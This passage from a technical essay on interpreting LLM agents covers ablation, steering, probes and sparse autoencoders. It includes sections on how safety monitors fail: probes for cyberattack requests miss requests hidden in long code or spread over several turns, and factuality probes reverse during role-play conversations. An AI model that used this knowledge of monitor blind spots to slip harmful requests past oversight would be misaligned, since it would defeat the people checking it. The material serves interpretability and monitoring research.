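The fitted slope is $-F$, the correct value, if only the disturbance $v$ varies ($\sigma_r = 0$), but $1/G$, which does not depend on the controller, if only the unseen $r$ varies. If both vary, the slope lies between these values. For example, with $G = 1$ and $F = 3$, the correct slope is −3, but the fitted slope is −1 if $r$ and $v$ have equal variance. If the variance of $r$ is three times that of $v$, the fitted slope is exactly zero, and the controller seems not to respond to its observations.

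Estimating the environment from the same data goes wrong in a similar way. Engineers usually do this separately for slow and fast fluctuations, because a process may respond differently to each. At a given frequency, let $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_v$ be the strengths of the fluctuations in $r$ and $v$. $G$ and $F$ are now complex numbers, which record delays as well as sizes, and a star marks the complex conjugate. The usual estimate of $G$ divides the cross-spectrum of $y$ and $u$, a measure of how they vary together, by the spectrum of $u$:

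$$\Phi_{yu} = \frac{G\Phi_r - F^*\Phi_v}{|1+GF|^2}, \qquad \Phi_u = \frac{\Phi_r + |F|^2\Phi_v}{|1+GF|^2},$$

$$\hat G = \frac{\Phi_{yu}}{\Phi_u} = \frac{G\Phi_r - F^*\Phi_v}{\Phi_r + |F|^2\Phi_v}.$$

With no disturbance, this is $G$. With $r = 0$ it is $-F^*/|F|^2$, which equals $-1/F$. The analyst set out to measure the environment and has measured the controller, upside down and with the sign reversed. (Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives the same estimate but with a minus sign in the denominator. That must be a slip, since the lecture's own expression for the spectrum of $u$ is a sum.)

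More data doesn't remove this kind of error, and it can make the wrong answer look more certain. In one exercise in Automatic Control Linköping's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students estimate a system from 10,000 measurements recorded under feedback. At finer frequency resolutions, noise passing through the feedback gives their estimate a peak that the true system doesn't have, with a narrow margin of uncertainty around it.

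Engineers have several remedies. They can vary $r$ on purpose and record it, so that some changes in the action are not caused by the disturbance. If they know the controller exactly, they can estimate the whole loop and solve for $G$. They can also model the disturbance along with the process, which Enqvist notes gives the right answer if the data vary enough and both models are flexible enough.

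None of these methods works equally well everywhere. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) finds that the estimates are least accurate at the frequencies where control is best. For nonlinear systems, including neural networks, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that its method of working backwards from the whole loop reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

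A language-model agent's software usually draws each token at random from probabilities that the network computes, so some of the variation in the agent's actions, unlike a factory's, is independent of the environment by design. If the harness records the probabilities, a researcher knows how large that variation is and can use it in place of a deliberately varied $r$.

### Opening the loop

A researcher with access to a network's weights doesn't have to rely on records. They can disconnect the network from its environment, give it any input, and see what it does. For Kennaway's controller, this would mean holding the perception at 0.1 and watching the output fall by 10 per second, which gives $k = 100$. Patching the Eiffel Tower prompt and editing the price on a saved page both work this way.

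The results about feedback are a problem for methods that look for correlations in recorded runs, but not for interpretability in general. They apply to Chaduvula and colleagues' ranking of which problems best predict a failed run by their airline agents. They are also a reason to be cautious about probes trained on recorded runs, since a probe can learn any regularity that the feedback loop produced.

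Interventions are harder to interpret if the loop stays closed. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed next to a thermostat. The thermostat turns the heating down, and the rest of the room gets colder. A person who didn't know about the thermostat might look for how the furnace detects candles. Kennaway also points out that trying to set a controlled variable to a chosen value either fails, because the controller counteracts the change, or succeeds by overpowering the controller, which puts the system in a state it seldom reaches in normal use.

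This matters for ablation, the practice of switching off part of a network to see whether it is needed, because the same part can look important or unimportant depending on what the researcher measures. In the controller with $g = 2$ and $c = 50$, an ablation that halved the controller's strength would change the output by only 1%, from $-0.495D$ to $-0.490D$. But it would nearly double the remaining error in the perception, from $0.0099D$ to $0.0196D$.

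An agent's success rate is like the output in this example. Suppose that switching off a component makes the kettle agent misread a price. The agent clicks on a kettle that is too expensive, sees the total at the checkout, goes back and picks another. The run still succeeds, so the component seems unnecessary. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually succeeded even after overlooking their first mistake, so an ablation that caused such a mistake might leave most runs successful. Similarly, a step that a researcher deletes from a model's written reasoning sometimes reappears later.

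Networks also compensate for damage within a single forward pass. In the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name (earlier work reviewed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this compensation for whole layers by ablating each one on 1,209 factual prompts and summing the changes in later layers' direct contributions.

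*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the calculation with a single attention head. The head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Rushing and Nanda trace part of this repair to the network's rescaling step, which was left out of the residual-stream equation earlier. This part of the repair needs no backup component, because removing one term from a sum can make the rescaling step enlarge the others.

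In an agent, later layers may compensate for some of the damage to earlier ones before the agent acts. After seeing the result, the agent may then undo much of what remains. Only this second kind of compensation is feedback in the thermostat's sense, since later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones in the same pass.

To separate repair inside the network from recovery through the environment, a researcher can first ablate a component on a fixed history and measure how the probabilities of the next action change. This measurement includes only repair inside the network. The researcher can then run the ablated agent freely to see how much of the change the agent corrects. A large effect in the first test and a small one in the second would suggest that the component matters for the action and that the agent can recover without it.

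### The test for a controlled variable

Researchers can use the pattern that makes recorded behaviour misleading to find out what a system is controlling. In the test for the controlled variable, they guess which quantity the system keeps steady, then apply a disturbance that should change it. If the quantity changes much less than expected, something is probably opposing the disturbance, and they look for whatever moved in the opposite direction.

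Powers demonstrated the test with four bars of light on a screen, each with its own hidden disturbance, and one handle that moved all four. The subjects chose one bar and held it steady. Because the handle always affected every bar, its movements alone didn't reveal the choice. Powers calculated how much each bar would have moved if the handle and the disturbances were unrelated, and compared this with its actual movement. The chosen bar moved far less than expected, while the others, over ten-minute runs, moved about as much as expected.

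Powers then covered the bars with cardboard, one at a time. Covering the chosen bar destroyed the subject's control over it, while covering the others made no difference. This second stage is essential because a quantity can hold steady without anything sensing and controlling it. When someone widens the bathtub's drain, for example, the water level falls until the outflow returns to its old value. But the bathtub has no sensor to cover, and Kennaway doesn't count it as a control system.

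The first guess about which feature a subject is holding constant may also be wrong. When Powers asked subjects to hold some other feature of the display constant, they could keep two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. Testing each bar separately would have missed these relationships.

Researchers can run the test without access to a model's weights, then use the result to decide what to look for inside the network. For the voucher example, they could run the agent on a copy of the shop and change the delivery charge, then the tax, then the discount. If each time the agent chooses a kettle whose price brings the total back to about £30, the total is a good candidate to look for.

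To test whether the agent relies on the total shown on the checkout page, the researcher can delete it. If the agent can then no longer keep the total at £30, it was relying on that line. If it still can, it is probably adding up the separate charges itself, and the researcher should look for that sum in the network's activations or in the agent's written reasoning. Any changes the researcher makes to the charges must also be small enough for the agent to offset by choosing a different kettle. If delivery alone cost £40, no kettle could bring the total down to £30, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't normally control the total.

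## Searching for the cause of one web agent's error

Testing for a controlled variable requires only the agent's behaviour, whereas Aghzal and colleagues looked inside a web agent for the cause of one frequent mistake. They used probes, steering, activation patching, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. Most of these tools found something, but the researchers still couldn't say why the agent makes the mistake.

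### The mistake

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Its tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. At each step, the harness gave the model the task, a simplified copy of the page, up to three of its earlier steps and a list of possible actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. The instructions let it change the copied action only by choosing text to type into a box and adding a short explanation. A run lasted at most ten steps.

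One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list had no such box. It did have a "Shop" link that would have opened the inventory.

The researchers call an action hallucinated if it isn't in the list. The model took 2,071 actions over 300 runs and hallucinated 32.6% of them. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) found that even frontier models invented page elements when they had only a few types of action to choose from. Poor execution of individual actions limited their agents more than poor planning did.

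The definition may cover more than one kind of error. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues separate surface-level failures, such as dropping a bracket from a link's identifier, from trajectory-level failures, where the model writes a well-formed action that follows from a bad plan. They count invented page elements as trajectory-level failures, but a miscopied identifier isn't in the list either, so some of the 32.6% may be copying errors.

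The logit lens supports the idea of a bad plan. When the model was about to hallucinate, its states in layers 21 to 27 mostly decoded to generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the top word was often the Chinese for "search", which the English word replaced in later layers. Before valid actions, the same layers decoded to words from the page. The model seems to choose an action without checking that the page allows it. But these layers are close to the output, so their states mostly show what the model is about to write, not why the list didn't prevent the error.

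### Which components are responsible?

For the sentence about John and Mary, 26 attention heads account for the answer. The assumption behind such results is that a small set of components and input positions, within one step, accounts for a behaviour across examples. Aghzal and colleagues call this assumption localisability.

Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that some hallucinations occur when MLPs outweigh attention heads, and that weakening certain MLPs and strengthening certain heads reduces these hallucinations. To test this idea, Aghzal and colleagues took steps on which the model had acted correctly and multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by ten. They also added random noise to one attention head at a time. Most of these changes had little effect.

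Some of these changes did cause hallucinations, but they looked different from the natural ones. When the researchers multiplied the output of the layer 15 MLP by ten, the model replaced a correct identifier with a garbled code beginning "VA R-1000000000", whereas a natural error names a plausible search box. The researchers take this as a sign that no single component contributes much. This is weak evidence, because such a large increase puts the network in a state it never otherwise reaches, and would probably produce nonsense whether or not that MLP plays a part in the natural errors.

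They then tried more than 40 settings, most of them combinations of heads and MLPs. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Valid actions are twice as common as hallucinated ones, so this would lower the overall error rate only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Tripling the output of the heads in layers 22 and 27 fixed 5.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 27.6% of valid ones.

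These results suggest that a researcher can't control the error by turning a small group of components up or down. They are weaker evidence that no circuit causes it, because tripling a head's output also amplifies whatever the head writes that is unrelated to the error, and backup components can hide the effect of changing only one part.

### Which part of the prompt is responsible?

The researchers also looked for the part of the prompt that leads to the error, using cases in which the model wrote "Search". They added noise to one stretch of text, which lowered the probability of "Search", and then restored saved activations at one layer and position at a time. In this table, the selector is the text the model uses to identify a page element.

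| Text with noise added | Probability of "Search" after noise | Largest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 |

The two numbers in each row add up to between 0.68 and 0.70, which is presumably close to the probability without noise. So noise in the task description barely changed the probability, while noise in the action list cut it roughly in half.

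The recovery of 0.360 is weaker evidence than it seems about where the computation happens, because it came from restoring the residual stream after the last layer. The network computes the next token directly from that state, so restoring it brings back the original answer wherever the earlier computation took place. Restoring attention outputs alone recovered at most 0.075, and MLP outputs at most 0.067. The drop to 0.325 is more useful, although noise over a whole list disturbs far more tokens than noise over a short task description.

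The action list matters, but the model might be reacting to a missing search box, the list's length or the wording of one entry. Researchers at Anthropic propose judging an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do on edited inputs. For instance, if misleading parameter names cause a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Knowing only that the action list matters isn't yet enough to predict the effect of any particular edit.

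The relevant text also changed from step to step. On half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector earlier in the run, which left a second copy in its history. When the researchers added noise to the action list on those steps, the model could still copy the selector from the history.

### Trying to build a matched pair

Patching also needs a fixed baseline, which requires inputs that stay comparable over time. Aghzal and colleagues call this stationarity. The model's hallucinated and valid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. To get closer to a controlled comparison, the researchers took first steps on which the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the model again. If it then hallucinated, they would have two prompts that differed in one list entry.

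This worked in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, Aghzal and colleagues report, the model simply picked another valid action.

The two runs also diverged quickly. At the next step, they chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the overlap between their pages (the number of words on both pages divided by the number on either) had fallen from 1 to 0.52. The overlap rose to 0.67 two steps later, perhaps because pages on the same site share menus. The study gives no comparable figures for two runs without a deletion, which might also diverge on live websites.

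The divergence makes it hard to copy activations between runs after the first step, but it doesn't affect patching within that step. The successful 38% are pairs with one controlled difference, much like the two landmark prompts, and the researchers could have patched them. Deleting an entry shifts the tokens after it, but replacing it with one of the same length would avoid this. However, a model whose preferred button is removed may err for a different reason than one that invents a search box unprompted. Resampling, which compares many continuations from one point, doesn't need a matched pair.

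### Predicting the error before the model writes

Another assumption, temporal locality, is that a decision is represented in the network at the moment it appears in the output. To test this, the researchers trained probes at each of the network's 28 layers to distinguish hallucinated actions from valid ones. No run supplied both training and test examples.

A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80 at layer 18 (0.5 is chance). Probes at the start of the selector did better, even at the first layer. But the model had already written its sentence of reasoning and the type of action before the selector, so those probes may partly be picking up information from that text.

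The researchers conclude that the model has already committed to the hallucination before it starts to write. But the error could also be predictable because the input makes it likely. For example, a probe could learn to recognise pages without a search box and predict the error well even if the model decides only later. The researchers don't report how well simple features of the prompt would predict the errors.

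Such early signals also appear in models that aren't acting as agents. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model produced any tokens, whether it would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so probe results should be compared with such baselines. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that probes can predict whether a model needs a tool to solve a task, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

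In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a prediction reflects the model's choice or only its input. They could read from the activations which tool a request called for. But a program that saw only the text of the request did about as well, so accuracy on that task couldn't show that they were reading the model's decision. The web-agent probe also needs to be compared with a program that sees only the input.

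### How steering can work without an explanation

A test that changes the activations gives stronger evidence. Aghzal and colleagues turned the probe into a steering vector. If $w$ holds the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the spread of each activation in the training data, the vector is

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}.$$

The vector $\hat v$ has length 1 and points towards valid actions. The researchers added $\alpha\hat v$ to the residual stream, using five values of $\alpha$ at each of six combinations of layer and position. The last column of this table shows their results extrapolated to all the recorded actions, assuming that the tested cases were typical.

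| Change to the network | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33% |
| Best scaling of heads and MLPs | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Best steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% | 26% |
| Best steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% | 9% |

It may seem odd that the researchers could fix 85% of the errors without knowing what caused them. This is possible because the residual stream is a running sum, so its position along the steering direction is also a sum:

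$$\hat v\cdot r_\ell = \hat v\cdot r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\hat v\cdot(A_k+M_k).$$

Suppose the model picks a listed action whenever this total is above zero. In one case, forty components have each lowered it by 0.1, leaving it at −4. Removing one component raises it to −3.9, and the model still hallucinates. Adding $5\hat v$ raises it to +1, and the model picks something from the list. (These numbers are made up, and a real network is less tidy.)

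Steering can correct the agent's error without revealing its cause, because it changes the total of many small contributions. A causal explanation has to account for the separate contributions and what produced them. Forty small contributions might come from the action list in one case and from the agent's history in another, and the same vector would correct both errors.

The vector may also do something more general than undo the error, such as strengthen the model's tendency to copy from the list. An action counts as "fixed" if it is in the list, even if it clicks an irrelevant link. The researchers scored single actions and don't report whether steering helped agents finish their tasks.

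The 85% fix rate is also uncertain. The percentages match 35 of 41 errors fixed and 9 of 129 valid actions broken. With only 41 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%, and the researchers picked this setting as the best of 30. Doubling that setting's strength fixed no errors and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

The study reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Wu and colleagues ran that control on tool choice, and random vectors switched at most three of 210 calls. They also tested whether their steering vectors merely raised the score of the target tool's name. That explained nearly all of the effect at the last layer, but in the middle layers at least 92% of the switches still occurred after they removed the part of the vector that raises tool names' scores. These controls give better evidence that a direction is involved in making a choice, and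 a web-agent study could use them too.

### A new list format and a ready-made autoencoder

Even a direction that affects the choice may be specific to the prompts used to find it. The original prompts gave the actions in JSON, a standard format for structured data. When the researchers switched to a numbered list but kept the same tasks and selectors, the probes got much worse. The best steering vector fixed 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid actions.

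The researchers conclude that the direction mixes hallucination with the format of the list. That's plausible, but besides changing the layout, the new prompt told the model to copy each selector "character for character" and to answer in a different format. And the vector still fixed more than half of the errors, so part of what it captured carried over. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers detected types of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data, although this doesn't test whether probes generalise to a new format.

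Finally, the researchers tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions. The ten directions that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack directions for what a model does when it acts, such as tracking a goal.

This is the study's weakest negative result. The researchers applied the autoencoder at layer 27 because patching had recovered the most there, but layer 27 is the final layer, and restoring it brings back the answer almost automatically. Layers 17 and 18, where the probes and steering worked, would have been more natural choices. Training an autoencoder on agent runs might help, but the researchers haven't tested that.

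### How much of the difficulty comes from acting?

All this evidence concerns one model, one kind of task and one kind of error. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge this in the earlier version of the study and say that they used only some of the available tools. They still expect other agents to pose the same problems. It's also hard to tell which problems arise because the agent acts and which would arise with any long, untidy prompt.

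Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, offer a useful comparison. They tried to explain models' failures by finding the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the answer back on course. They also required the model to prefer the wrong token clearly. Clean pairs were rare even on short prompts:

| Type of task | Average prompt length in tokens | Failures with a clean pair |
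|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 54 | 20.8% |
| Writing code | 169 | 19.6% |
| Mathematics | 116 | 40.7% |
| Acting as an agent | 12,374 | 17.0% |

The agent tasks had the lowest share, but the share for following short instructions was only four points higher. This evidence is rough because the models differed between tasks, but it suggests that realistic failures generally lack clean comparisons, and that acting may add only a little to the problem.

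The early probe result isn't specific to acting either, as the work on trivia and programming shows. Sensitivity to a list's format isn't specific to acting, since anyone can reformat a list in an ordinary prompt. The clearest effects of acting are the second copy of a selector in the agent's history and the rapid divergence between runs. The earlier version of the study mentions another effect: the same computation inside the model can lead to different outcomes if the website has changed. The later version drops this assumption of a closed system, and neither version tests it.

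The study's existing data could help separate these explanations. At the first step of a run, the agent hasn't acted yet, so its input is just a long prompt. If components are as hard to identify in first-step errors as in later ones, acting isn't the main reason for the difficulty. The 300 runs would supply up to 300 first steps, but the study doesn't report them separately.

Wu and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. When they steered the same Qwen model on single requests with a fixed list of 15 tools, it switched to the target tool in 73% of pairs. In two smaller models, they also identified individual components that carried the choice. Across three models, steering worked on only 31% to 43% of calls taken from stored multi-step conversations. Those conversations used real tools with similar names, which made switching harder, so acting in an environment may not explain the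 lower success rate.

They also tested the readout during live runs of 20 airline customer-service tasks, replacing the tool named in the model's output with the one its activations indicated. Success rates changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### What the researchers propose

Aghzal and colleagues want benchmarks in which the true cause of a failure is known. Each would have to specify an environment and a range of runs as well as a model, and identify what triggered each failure. Knowing the trigger would have settled much of the uncertainty in their own study, where nothing indicated which part of the prompt the agent had relied on.

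They also call for methods that can trace a cause through many components and steps, and for ways to build comparisons when the environment keeps changing. They would train sparse autoencoders on agent runs and track how a plan forms over time. Tracking a plan is harder if directions change meaning during a long interaction. Another open question is whether a planning circuit found in a web agent would also appear in a coding agent.

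Aghzal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests and better training do not remove the need to study a model's internals. They say that tests can miss rare failures and show when an agent fails but not why, while training can remove a visible failure and damage something else inside the model. Their case study only partly supports this argument, since the probe and steering vector were useful but did not reveal why the agent failed.

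*Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution*, a companion paper, sets out the broader framework to which the web-agent study belongs. The framework combines behavioural analysis with mechanistic interpretability at several levels, and the study covers only the mechanistic level. Behavioural tests could narrow down which step and which part of the prompt to examine before anyone searches the network. One way to begin is the method in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which divides a run into observations, reasoning and tool calls, and estimates how much each contributed to a later action. For the CarMax error, a researcher could first remove the earlier steps from the prompt, then add a real search box to the list, and patch activations only after one of these edits had changed what the model did.

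## Reading internal states over a long interaction

Aghzal and colleagues' probes performed much worse when the format of the action list changed. An agent's input also changes at every step of a run, so a researcher who finds a direction on short prompts and then tracks it for fifty steps is assuming that it represents the same thing throughout.

A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score, $\phi = w\cdot x + b$, and can learn to use anything in the activations that correlates with its training label. Suppose a probe for true answers has learned $\phi = T + 2C$, where $T$ is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and $C$ is +1 if the answer is what the conversation calls for and −1 if it isn't. On short factual questions, $T$ and $C$ always match, so true answers score 3, false ones score −3, and the probe appears to work perfectly. Later, in a conversation that calls for a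 false answer, the true answer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the false one scores −1 + 2 = +1. The probe now ranks the false answer higher, although $T$ hasn't changed. In this conversation, the ranking would also be reversed if $T$ had flipped, so we can't tell from the reversal alone whether $T$ changed.

### Factuality in Gemma 3

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They prepared yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This captures how the model represents an answer it is reading, even one it wouldn't give itself. They then fit a logistic regression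 on 90% of the questions to find the direction that best separated true answers from false ones, and tested it on the other 10%.

To track the direction over a conversation, they used a margin. For each question $q_i$ with true answer $a_i^+$ and false answer $a_i^-$,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Here is an invented example with two questions:

| | True answer's score | False answer's score | Difference |
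|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin falls from 7 to −6, so the direction now separates the answers backwards. A change that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. If a conversation lowered all the scores by 2, the margin would stay at 7, but a monitor that counts scores above zero as true would reject the true answer to question 2. Something like this happened in one of the conversations below, where all the answers drifted towards the non-factual side.

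The first test was a game of "opposite day". The user told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and two examples followed, including one that said the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, false answers to new questions scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

The model had also started giving false answers, so the direction might have tracked only whichever answer was expected. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as true. In the example above, this would force the weight on $C$ towards zero.

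They tried this sturdier direction on two conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
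|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

(The researchers counted it as false that the model has conscious experiences. They added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less debatable.)

This selectivity can mislead someone monitoring a long interaction. They might check a probe halfway through with a few science questions, find that it still works, and keep trusting it on the topic where it has reversed.

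The researchers inserted both scripted conversations into Gemma's input as though Gemma had written them. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the scores shifted in much the same way. So reading the accumulated context is enough to reverse a direction, even if the model doesn't act or produce the text. Agents are exposed to this problem because they work with long histories, and analysing a frozen run as a fixed input wouldn't remove it.

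The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it did no better than chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, which ruled out further tests.

### Belief, role or faulty probe

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model took up a role than that the conversation changed what it believes. They had another model write an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma read the script, its scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth with the speaker, whereas a settled belief would have stayed the same.

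In another test, the chakra conversation ends with an added exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier answers. The addition moved the margin back considerably, but not enough to make it positive.

Stories changed the scores much less than conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores for questions about it. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversation on the same subject. This fits the interpretation that the model is playing a role in the conversations, since a story contains similar claims but doesn't give the model a part to play.

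It's also possible that the probe never measured factuality. Its training covered only two situations, ordinary questions and opposite day. Including opposite day rules out a direction that tracks the expected answer. The direction could still track some other property that matches truth in both situations, such as agreement with what the speaker has seriously maintained so far. In a conversation about chakras, that property no longer matches the truth.

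One could test this by fitting a direction on topical questions from many conversations and trying it on a new one. If it separated true answers from false ones, the information would still be present and the original probe would have missed it. Lampinen and colleagues used only a handful of conversations, too few for this test. They also tried a method that looks for a direction without labels, but it was less robust and often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

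### Steering late in a conversation

The effect of steering can reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Without a prior conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect before and after. A steering vector that passes a check in one long context may therefore fail in another. This doesn't show that the factuality direction affects answers, because the two directions come from different positions in the text.

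Other changes are more gradual. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fits a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and finds that directions from neighbouring turns are the most alike, so the direction drifts steadily over the discussion. To correct for this, the paper fits a single direction on all the turns together.

*DIAL* (2026) reports that a steering method trained only on single responses weakens over a conversation. When ten requests formed one conversation, the method's average score from the second turn on was 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately. By the tenth turn, its score had fallen to 0.75. A version trained with earlier turns included in half of its examples stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Training on longer interactions helped, but a researcher has to know roughly what those interactions will look like.

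### A short request in a long input

A probe can also fail on long inputs even when its direction still means the same thing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes only on short prompts and conversations. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, with harmful requests placed before, after or between large bodies of ordinary code.

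| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

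The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 4.5. In a million-token prompt it is almost exactly −1, which is what it would be without the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still takes a weighted average, so enough harmless text can outweigh the request.

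The new designs fixed most of this. The one in the third row averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so text outside that window can't dilute it. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. Keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer input has more chances to contain something harmless that scores high. One variant missed none of the long attacks but raised a false alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts.

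The main new designs still missed between 22% and 32% of attacks spread over several turns, where the conversation starts innocently and gradually becomes malicious. Their training data included conversations of this kind, so perhaps no single window contains enough evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and judged it, missed 13.5%. An agent's run may be more like these attacks than like one harmful sentence in a lot of code, since whether a command is dangerous can depend on what the agent did twenty steps earlier.

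### Sparse autoencoders and slow information

A sparse autoencoder takes each token's activation separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that this amounts to a statistical assumption. Training adds up one reconstruction error and one sparsity penalty per token. Write $c_t$ for the autoencoder's list of feature strengths at token $t$ and $\mathcal{R}$ for the penalty. Minimising the sum is then equivalent to finding the most probable features when their prior probability is

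$$P(c_1,\dots,c_T) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}(c_t)}.$$

Under a product like this, each token's features are independent of every other token's, and the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout the text.

Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew with position in the text. If an autoencoder can use only 20 features per token and the context needs more, it has to drop some, and it can then give two nearly identical activations different sets of features.

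To see what gets lost, they split the activations into one part that changes slowly over the text and one that changes quickly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features of standard autoencoders scored 0.54 with the fast part and about 0.36 with the slow part. In a story, the features mostly grouped tokens by word rather than by event, so every "and" went together. For the kettle agent, a standard autoencoder might have clear features for the word "basket" and a price on the page, but weaker ones for the fact that the agent is still comparing kettles and has £30 to spend.

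Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the new part. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes, and it grouped a story's tokens by event. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

Some of this success is expected by design, since a component that reads the earlier text should be good at capturing what persists. The predictable part also isn't sparse, which makes it harder to break down into features a person can name. Causal evidence is limited. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a random walk through a small network of nine words, then edited its internal state to move it to a different word. Its next predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. They acknowledge that the method still assumes the new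 parts are independent. Training it on Llama models was also often unstable until they changed how it selects features.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a different approach, assuming that high-level features stay similar across nearby tokens. Both methods decide in advance which part of the representation should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. They had noticed that after an ordinary feature switches on, later activations keep pointing partly in its direction. In their version, each feature has a running state $s$. At every token, the state becomes a weighted average of its old value and the feature's current activation $a$:

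$$s_{\text{new}} = \rho\, s_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\,a.$$

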